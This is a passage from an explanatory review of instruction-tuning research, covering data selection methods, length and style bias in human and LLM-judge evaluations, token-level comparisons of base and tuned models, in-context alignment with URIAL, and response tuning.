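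Ivison and colleagues tested RDS+ on seven benchmarks, selecting from pools of up to 5.8 million examples. The table gives average scores. "Balanced" samples draw equally from each source in the pool, as far as the source's size allows.

| Examples chosen | Random | Balanced random | RDS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 per task, from 200,000 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 46.4 |
| 10,000 per task, from 5.8 million | 40.7 | 41.1 | 50.5 |
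| 326,000 for all tasks, from 5.8 million | 44.5 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| 939,000 for all tasks, from the Tülu 3 pool | 74.6 | 74.7 | 76.1 |

The first three rows use Llama 2 7B and the last uses Llama 3.1 8B. RDS+ improved with a larger pool, presumably because it contained closer matches, but four of the seven methods tested at both pool sizes got worse. Selecting examples with RDS+ had an especially large effect on mathematics. Llama 2 7B scored 17.4% on GSM8K after training on 10,000 random examples from the full pool, and 33.9% after training on 10,000 that RDS+ chose for that benchmark. The choice of examples can evidently affect measured skill as well as style.

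Unlike most of the other methods, RDS+ had the advantage of query examples from the same kinds of task as the tests. When the queries instead came from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, RDS+ scored 50.4 on the 5.8-million pool, almost as high as before, but 67.3 on the Tülu 3 pool, seven points below the score for a random sample. The RDS+ results are therefore good evidence for selection when the developer knows the task, but not for selection by a general measure of quality.

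RDS+ also has to run the whole pool through a model. When that computation is included, RDS+ was more efficient than random selection only for sets of roughly 326,000 examples or more. Each RDS+ score comes from a single run, which matters little for a gap of nine points but makes the 1.4-point lead in the last row less certain.

The main studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Pool | Examples chosen | Random samples | Selects for the test tasks | Result |
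|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 52,002 | 9,229 | 1 | No | Selection ahead |
| Diddee and Ippolito | 15,000 to 196,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 3 | No | Only DEITA consistently ahead, on AlpacaEval |
| Xia and colleagues | 440,000 and 1 million | 10,000 and 50,000 | 5 | No | No method significantly ahead |
| Ivison and colleagues | 200,000 to 5.8 million | 10,000 to 2.5 million | 3 | Yes, for RDS+ | RDS+ ahead |

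Pool size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, since selection failed on a million examples and succeeded on 200,000. Knowing the target task seems to matter more. LESS, for example, estimates how training on a candidate would change the model's weights, and prefers candidates whose effect resembles that of examples from the target task. Xia and colleagues gave it 1,000 random examples as the target instead, which removed most of the method's purpose, and it did no better than random selection.

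### Results from 2026

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, used LESS as intended, selecting 500 to 10,000 examples for each of five tasks. With Llama 2 7B, LESS with the same turn-taking rule did best on three of the tasks, and RDS+ did best on GSM8K. Targeted selection usually beat random samples when the sets were small, but its lead shrank as the sets grew. The ranking of methods also depended on the pool of examples. With Dolci Instruct, a newer dataset, RDS+ often matched or beat LESS. On one hard exam benchmark, Qwen3 4B did better with no tuning than with any of the selected sets.

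Nayak and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how far the best-matched set can outperform a random one. Its leading term falls as B^(−1/d), where B is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions in the vectors. They use 8,192 dimensions, so going from 500 to 10,000 examples lowers this term by only about 0.04%. The bound is therefore consistent with selection beating random choice at much larger set sizes than it did in their experiments. The proof also assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks.

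When there is no particular target task, the best recent results come from covering the pool evenly. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples, then picked one example at random from each. They tested this on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3 with OLMo 2 7B, and it beat random selection in 11 of 15 comparisons (three benchmarks at five sample sizes) and tied in one. With 2,500 examples, it slightly outperformed the full 50,000 on MMLU and BBH, but it scored 31.8% on programming, compared with 36.5% for a random sample. On datasets covering a single kind of question, it did about as well as random selection, probably because a random sample already covers such data well.

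Choosing the hardest examples worked much worse than choosing at random. The 500 examples with the highest perplexity, meaning those the model predicted worst, led to a BBH score of 11.5%, compared with 47.4% for 500 random ones. Choosing the hardest example within each cluster did not help either.

*H-MSAE* (Cui, Cui and colleagues, 2026) selects examples for both coverage and quality. It breaks a numerical representation of each conversation into learned concepts, then adds examples one at a time, favouring those that have high quality scores and contain concepts the set still lacks. It also limits how many examples come from each length range, because the quality scorer tends to favour short ones. On three sizes of Qwen3, training on 50,000 examples chosen this way from Tülu 3's 939,000 beat training on either a random sample or the full dataset. This is the strongest recent result for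 general-purpose selection, but the set is 50 times the size of LIMA's.

Two other papers report that a selected subset beats the full dataset. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found this with 10% of an Alpaca-style dataset. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) found it with 70,000 examples from a pool of two million. Its method scored 0.71 points above training on the full data and 1.36 above RDS+, so RDS+ did slightly worse than the full data.

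But random samples can also beat the full dataset. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored higher when trained on 10,000 random examples than on the full data for all three pools tested (66.8 versus 64.0 for one of them). Llama 3 8B Instruct scored higher with the full data each time.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found no clear benefit from selecting reasoning examples by how well structured they were. A model trained on the 15,607 top-scoring examples averaged 69.5, the same as one trained on all 62,562. Without a random sample for comparison, selection could have looked successful, but a random 15,607 gave 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The researchers had predicted in advance that selection would win by more than two points.

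### Choosing 1,000 examples today

Someone choosing 1,000 examples for a general assistant has little reason to score them for quality. A varied random sample is a good default, ideally drawn evenly from the different sources or clusters in the pool. Even coverage helps only modestly at this size. With 500 examples, Pandia and colleagues found that it beat random selection by about one point on MMLU and BBH and gave no improvement on programming.

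A random sample can still go badly wrong if the mixture is unsuitable. *MOSAIC* (Dou and Yang, 2026) tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a random mixture of safety and instruction-following data totaling about a million tokens, close to the size of LIMA's dataset. The model's IFEval score fell from 74.7% to 47.3%, and it refused many more harmless requests. *MOSAIC* then adjusted the mixture over several rounds to fix the model's failures, and the same amount of data raised the score to 78.2%. The model had already been through post-training, so a base model might react differently, but it makes sense to check what a pool contains before sampling from it.

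Selection is more likely to help when the assistant has a specific job. A few dozen examples of that job are enough to search a pool with RDS+ or LESS. Nayak and colleagues found the largest gains with small training sets. They also found that a model with only 135 million weights could be used to select useful examples for a much larger one, which greatly reduces the computation needed for selection.

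Correcting or rewriting the responses is also practical with only 1,000 examples, and it helped Zhao and colleagues more than their selection rule did. Anyone who tries a selection method should compare the selected set with at least three random samples of the same size, on the tasks the assistant will have to do.

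## Do length and style inflate the scores?

Much of the evidence for small-data tuning comes from preference tests, in which raters compare two answers. Raters can see length, headings and a confident tone immediately, but a wrong date or a faulty step in an argument can take minutes to find, and a rater who doesn't know the subject may never find it. A thousand examples can teach a model to write tidy, confident, detailed answers. If raters reward those features for their own sake, preference tests make small-data tuning look better than it is.

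### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs and reported that the tuned models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. They tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of this data. LIMA's 750,000 tokens fall near the bottom of that range.

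About 70 crowd workers compared the tuned models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts in a blind test. They rated roughly 70% of the tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. That figure counts ties in the tuned models' favour, as LIMA's headline figures do. If raters call 40% of pairs a tie, two equally good models will each score 70%. Even so, near-parity with ChatGPT was remarkable for a 13-billion-parameter model, and the team was "initially surprised" by it.

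However, the tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse, on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

The tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. After tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second sample from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and a tuned model were asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the tuned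 model's was completely wrong.

The human test was also easier than it might seem, because it left out coding, one of the areas where the models were weak. The team had removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. GPT-4, the second judge, gave ratings that followed the same trends as the crowd workers', which suggests that replacing people with an LLM judge doesn't solve the problem.

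A much narrower dataset did raise accuracy. The team took ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Base model | Before tuning | Tuned on broad ChatGPT data | Tuned on 6,000 similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

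The 13B model closed seven of the eleven points between itself and ChatGPT, but it may not have learned many new facts. The benchmark requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the 6,000 training answers were only a few words long. A model tuned on long conversations may put the right name in the middle of a paragraph and get no credit. The format of the answers could therefore explain some of the gain in the last column and some of the loss in the column before it.

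Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model's abilities come mainly from pretraining and that light fine-tuning helps it use knowledge it already has. Their results support the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim about knowledge. The results also weaken the kind of evidence LIMA relied on, because raters judged their models favorably even though the models had far less knowledge than ChatGPT.

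### Correcting win rates for length

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. For each instruction, AlpacaEval's judge gives the probability that a model's answer beats the baseline's, which comes from GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could easily raise the win rate by prompting a model for more detail. When the researchers asked the baseline model to answer with as much detail as possible, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the win rate fell to 22.9%.

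Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m is

σ( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh((len_m − len_b) / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The formula adds up three effects:

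- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the general difference in strength between the two models.
- **Length.** The difference in length is divided by s, the standard deviation of such differences across the instructions. The tanh function flattens out, so that a very long answer gains little over a long one. φ measures how much length sways the judge.
- **Instruction.** γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

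After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions to get the length-controlled win rate.

Suppose a benchmark has only two instructions and the model is slightly weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, φ = 1 and no instruction term. The model's answer is 400 words longer than the baseline's on the first instruction and the same length on the second. The standard deviation s of these differences is 200 words, so the length term is tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 for the first instruction and 0 for the second. The predicted win probabilities are σ(0.56) ≈ 64% and σ(−0.4) ≈ 40%, which average to a raw win rate of 52%. Without the length term, both probabilities are 40%, so the corrected win rate is 40%, and the model appeared slightly ahead only because one of its answers was longer.

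Scores for real models moved in both directions. A version of Mistral tuned by Snorkel, whose answers were on average 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The largest falls in rank were among open models that had been through RLHF, which would make sense if their developers had been optimising for AlpacaEval.

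The correction also reduced how much the baseline model's score varied when it was asked for more or less detail, from a range of 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also prefer long answers, so closer agreement with them suggests only that the judge had favoured length more than people do.

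Training a model on the longest responses in a dataset could easily inflate its scores, but checks by Zhao and colleagues suggest that length alone didn't explain their model's wins.

### Style control on human votes

Chatbot Arena's operators later applied a similar correction to the votes themselves, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. The usual rating method gives each model a strength β and predicts that model A beats model B with probability σ(β_A − β_B). Style control adds terms for four features of the two answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature the method computes

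(feature_A − feature_B) / (feature_A + feature_B)

and then normalises the result. Dividing by the sum means that answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. The regression fits the models' strengths and the weights of the style features together, so a model gets less credit for votes that its style would explain.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. At that weight, one extra unit of normalised length raises the chance of winning an otherwise even match from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be long. After controlling for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose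 from 16th to 10th.

Voters on a different leaderboard also preferred longer answers a year later. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also favoured answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

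Tone also matters to voters. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, an extension from April 2025, added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped once the ranking accounted for tone. Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters, and Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. The style-controlled ranking was the default view of the text leaderboard by late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*.

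### What newer LLM judges reward

LLM judges have changed since 2023 and no longer all lean the same way. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, the content was identical, but one answer used markdown formatting, such as lists and headings, and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the formatted or longer answer.

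| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

There were only 50 expanded pairs, so the two slightly negative values may be noise. The preference for markdown is much clearer, and it seems stronger in the judges than in people. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on 30 of the pairs, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are too few to show what readers in general prefer.

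These judges date from 2024 and 2025. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five judges from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) and two older ones. Each test started with a better and a worse answer, both factually correct, and changed the wording of one. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed after the rewording than when the researchers sent the same prompt again.

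| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | The five 2026 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Padding the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Giving either answer an emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding in both better and worse answers. The 2026 judges marked it down, so padding the worse answer hardly changed their verdicts, while padding the better one often did. Developers can therefore no longer rely on redundant sentences to sway a judge. Extra detail might still work, since the padding in this test was designed to add no information. The study also didn't vary lists or headings, so the preference for markdown may well persist in the newest judges.

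Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. This looks like the opposite of what Arena's voters do, but the rewrites were extreme. One angry answer to an arithmetic question about car prices included "for crying out loud". Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that such rewrites may make an answer less clear, in which case the judges were partly right to mark it down.

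An LLM judge's verdicts may be a poor measure of the qualities a developer cares about. *Style Outweighs Substance*, presented at a 2025 machine learning conference, compared LLM judges' preferences with results on a large set of more concrete tests and found no correlation.

### When length is useful

One objection to all these corrections is that readers often have good reason to prefer a longer answer. It may cover a case the shorter one leaves out, and headings help people find what they need. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides the quality of an answer into "desirability", such as trustworthiness, which doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which does. A correction that removes the whole effect of length also removes credit for the extra information. LMSYS concedes this and gives the example of a reasoning question where working through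 the steps makes an answer longer and more likely to be right.

An experiment with practising lawyers shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better ones were almost always longer. Lawyers preferred the better document in 70.3% of 300 comparisons. The team then had the model rewrite each weaker document to be longer than the better one and showed the new pairs to the same lawyers, who preferred the better document in 43.7% of comparisons.

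If reversing the lengths changed nothing else, the first figure is 50 + Q + L and the second is 50 + Q − L, where L is the advantage linked to length and Q is the rest. This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the better documents' original lead was linked to their length. But the longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, so Yang and colleagues can't tell how much of L is bias. Their result does show that even experts' preferences can depend heavily on length.

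Corrections can therefore err in both directions. Dubois and colleagues showed overcorrection by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of their regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps the length effect small lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

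Length control may also correct too little. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changed only the length it requested from a tuned Llama 3 8B, and the model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a model may write a better or worse answer when asked for a different length.

*One Bias After Another* (2026), which studies reward models, notes that attempts to remove length bias often "overcorrect" and harm performance. Its more modest goal, which avoids part of the problem, is that wordiness alone should never lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a right one. Its tests use school mathematics questions, where researchers can lengthen an answer without changing whether it is correct. By the paper's standard, it was fine for raters to like the ChatGPT imitators' lists and summaries,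 as long as they also noticed when the answers were wrong.

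## How little makes a base model follow instructions?

Lin and colleagues compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time to see which parts of an answer tuning changes. A grade for the whole answer can't show this. The models' token choices differed surprisingly rarely. The researchers then tried to turn base models into assistants without changing any weights. Later researchers have made base models follow instructions with even less intervention.

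### Which tokens tuning changes

The comparison has three steps:

1. Give the tuned model a question and record its answer, letting it pick its most probable token each time (greedy decoding).
2. At every position in that answer, give the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
3. Find where the tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's candidates, from most to least probable.

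A position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. Suppose a tuned model names the smallest dog breed in nine tokens, with these invented ranks:

| Token | Sure | ! | The | smallest | breed | is | the | Chihuahua | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in base model | 35 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the nine positions (67%) are unshifted, and eight (89%) are within the top three. The only shifted token is "Sure", which carries no information about dogs.

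For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were within the top three, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Two other pairs, whose tuned versions had SFT but no RLHF, also had few shifted tokens. The tokens that shifted most were greetings, connecting words such as "However", list openers such as "Here", and words of refusal or apology. In one answer about Chihuahuas, the breed's name and details of its size were mostly at unshifted positions.

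The two models' predictions also became more similar as the answer went on. After about five tokens, the tuned model's token ranked on average within the base model's top five, and near the end of an answer its probability under the base model could approach 1.

Lin and colleagues take this as direct evidence that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. The evidence about knowledge is good, since the base model would often have given the same fact at the same point.

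The test is much weaker evidence about behaviour, because the base model never writes an answer. When it reaches "Chihuahua", it has already read an opening that the tuned model wrote. Left alone, it might have started a list of quiz questions. At the rates for Llama 2 7B, a 200-token answer contains about 45 tokens that the base model wouldn't have ranked first, including about 16 outside its top three. A different token at any of these points could change the rest of the answer. Hewitt and colleagues draw a related analogy with chess, where a weak engine may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which of the other 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

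*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows how much a few tokens can matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with a version trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two gave nearly identical next-token probabilities at more than 98% of positions. Yet the trained version solved about 25% of the problems in AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, while the base model solved 8%.

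The team then had the base model write solutions, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed by more than a threshold. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, under 4% of the total, raised the base model's score to over 25%. Putting 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered the trained model's score to about 8%. Most of the tokens the base model supplied looked reasonable, and a human reader might have considered them interchangeable with the originals.

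A small share of changed tokens can therefore accompany a threefold difference in score on hard problems, so the number of shifted tokens doesn't show whether training changed style or skill. In another respect, the results match those of Lin and colleagues. Where the two models diverged, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. Training had mostly reordered options that were already likely under the base model. In a version tuned by SFT, the changes were spread over many more positions.

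### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning mostly changes style, a prompt that demonstrates the style might work as well. This is a form of in-context learning, which steers a model with examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Lin and colleagues use a 671-word prompt called URIAL. It contains general rules for an assistant, adapted from the system prompt of Llama 2's chat version, and three questions with sample answers. The first question is about renewable energy, the second is a request to play a detective, and the third is about how to torture a friend who stole money. The first two answers restate the question, give details in a numbered list and end with a summary. The third is a refusal that expresses sympathy and suggests alternatives.

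GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary prompts for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded answers to 200 harmful prompts for safety. The table shows the average of the six grades, on a scale of 1 to 5. "Template only" means the prompt marked where the question ended and the answer began, but contained no examples.

| Base model | Template only | URIAL | Developer's assistant version |
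|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples instead of the restyled ones. Its factuality grade rose from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL, although it can't have learned much about the test questions from three examples. The model may have answered more carefully, but its answers also grew from 87 words to 200, and GPT-4 may have graded them as more accurate because they seemed more thorough. Lin and colleagues expect that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and work as interactive agents.

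Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on nine base models with MT-Bench's two-turn conversations. The table gives scores for six of them.

| Base model | Turn 1, URIAL | Turn 1, official assistant | Turn 2, URIAL | Turn 2, official assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
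| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL scored higher in the first turn only on Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. In the second turn it scored lower on all nine models, with a gap of four points on GPT-4. The prompt contains only single exchanges, so the base model has no example of answering a follow-up question. Adding a second turn to each example raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but raised Mistral 7B v0.2's only from 5.55 to 5.68.

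Part of URIAL's success came from how the software chose tokens. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model did much worse when the software instead drew tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The official assistant scored about the same under every setting.

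Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, offer an explanation for this difference. They measure a model's branching factor,

B = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt, a measure of how unpredictable they are, and N is their length in tokens. If a model always had four equally likely next tokens, B would be 4. Tuned Llama models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of an answer the gap was sometimes tenfold, for example 1.2 against 12. A base model that picks tokens at random therefore has many ways to go wrong, especially in the first few words, when it is still settling what kind of text to write.

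Starting the base model's answer with a short opening in an assistant's style also quickly lowered the model's branching factor. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that tuning steers a model toward words like "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model could already produce.

Adding examples to the prompt helps, but Zhao and colleagues found that scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples drawn from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 high-quality examples. They also searched 100 candidates for the best additions to URIAL. Three additions raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.81, still short of the official instruct model's 8.27. Since the search maximised the MT-Bench score, some of that gain may be specific to that benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the same additions raised the win rate only from 7.28% to 8.19%. *RIDE* (2025) also tries to improve the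 choice and style of the examples, and keeps the number at three.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data, which is a fairer test than comparing URIAL with an official assistant. On Mistral 7B v0.2, even three examples were enough for fine-tuning to work. The two methods had almost the same first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning kept improving beyond that. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match prompting's best score.

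Fine-tuning on more SkillMix examples improved answers to follow-up questions in the second turn, even though SkillMix contains only single exchanges. Adding more of the examples to the prompt made those answers worse than the base model's. Fine-tuning evidently taught something more general than the pattern in the examples, while the prompted model seems to have copied that pattern too closely.

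### Answers without questions

Zhao and colleagues also took URIAL's examples apart. The table shows first-turn MT-Bench scores.

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Questions with answers from unrelated subjects | 4.13 | 3.73 |

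Prompts with only example answers worked almost as well as prompts with question-answer pairs. A base model apparently needs examples of an assistant's answers, but can infer how they relate to questions. Mismatched pairs made its responses much worse, so the model does use the relation between questions and answers when the prompt shows one.

Hewitt and colleagues found the same thing with fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses with every instruction replaced by an empty string, a method they call response tuning. They used AlpacaEval's judge, with the correction for length, to compare models against one tuned on the full LIMA pairs, so a 50% win rate would mean a model was equally good. The response-tuned model won 43.3% of comparisons, and the base model won 2.4%. For OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, the win rates were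 43.7% and 4.7%.

Two checks rule out simple explanations for why response tuning works. The chat template's markers contain the words "user" and "assistant", which might have cued the model to respond to instructions, but response tuning still had a win rate of 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced those words. About a tenth of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which would let a model infer the request. Rewriting those responses left OLMo's win rate almost unchanged, at 43.3%.

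To explain the result, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a base model already knows which answer belongs to which question. They took pairs of examples from the Alpaca data and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction),

where the other response belongs to a different instruction. This held 80.4% of the time for base Llama 2 7B and 77.4% after tuning on LIMA, where guessing would give 50%. On their account, the base model prefers a tiramisu recipe to a poem when someone asks for tiramisu, but gives a still higher probability to text that isn't an answer at all, such as another request. Response tuning makes answers in general more probable, and the base model's existing preference then selects the right one.

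The ranking result supports the idea that the model learned the link between instructions and responses in pretraining, but the test is easy. A model can match a recipe to a request for a recipe by vocabulary alone, without accounting for whether the user wanted it short or vegetarian.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated response tuning on newer base models and had people rate the results. When Llama 3.1 8B was tuned on LIMA's responses, raters found 87% of its answers acceptable, compared with 93% after ordinary instruction tuning. They found 95% of the base model's answers unacceptable. In direct comparisons, people called 82% of pairs a tie, preferred the instruction-tuned model in 13% and preferred the response-tuned model in 5%. GPT-4, which could not call a tie, chose the response-tuned model 40% of the time.

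An and colleagues read the cases that response tuning had lost and often found that the instruction-tuned model had used a format better suited to the request. This may account for much of the gap between 43% and 50%. Training on answers alone teaches a model the range of available formats, and training on pairs of instructions and answers also teaches it when to use each.

Response tuning can also teach a model when to refuse. An and colleagues added between 100 and 500 refusals to 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests that prompted them. Gemma 2 9B then refused many harmful requests, at rates approaching those of a model trained on the full request-response pairs, although it needed more examples to reach those rates. The two models refused harmless requests about equally often. The training refusals included explanations of which safety policy applied, so they revealed a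 good deal about the missing requests, but the model still had to recognise when a new request fell under the policy.

### Narrow data and hand-written rules

Response tuning still shows a model the full range of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues next trained each model on only one kind of task, then tested it on the same general requests as before. The table shows win rates against the model tuned on LIMA.

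| Training data | Examples | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only to write poems could still write an ordinary biography or recipe. Answers often kept traces of the training format, though. When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on recipes answered with a hyphenated list like a recipe's ingredient list, and the model trained on mathematics tended to end its answers with four hash signs and a number. Answers resembled the training data more closely when the requests were similar to it.

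The chess model was the exception, responding to almost everything with a list of moves. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, so the model learns to assign very high probability to those moves at the start of any response.

These results show that training data doesn't need to cover a type of request for the model to handle it, but the content of the data may still matter. "Write a poem called X", followed by a poem, is still an example of someone asking for something and getting it. The chess data has only the players' ratings in place of a request, which might be another reason it failed.

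The last experiment used no training at all. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities at every step:

- **Stop eventually.** The token that ends the answer gets a score of 15/250 for each token written so far.
- **Change 15 tokens.** Some get a fixed penalty, such as −5 for "I" and −6 for "should", because base models often used these words to refuse for no reason. Angle brackets, which the chat template contains, get −4. Exclamation marks and some formatting symbols get +1.
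- **Avoid repetition.** Any token that has already appeared gets −1.5.

The combined probability of a token w after the text x is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) · p_rules(w | x) / Z(x),

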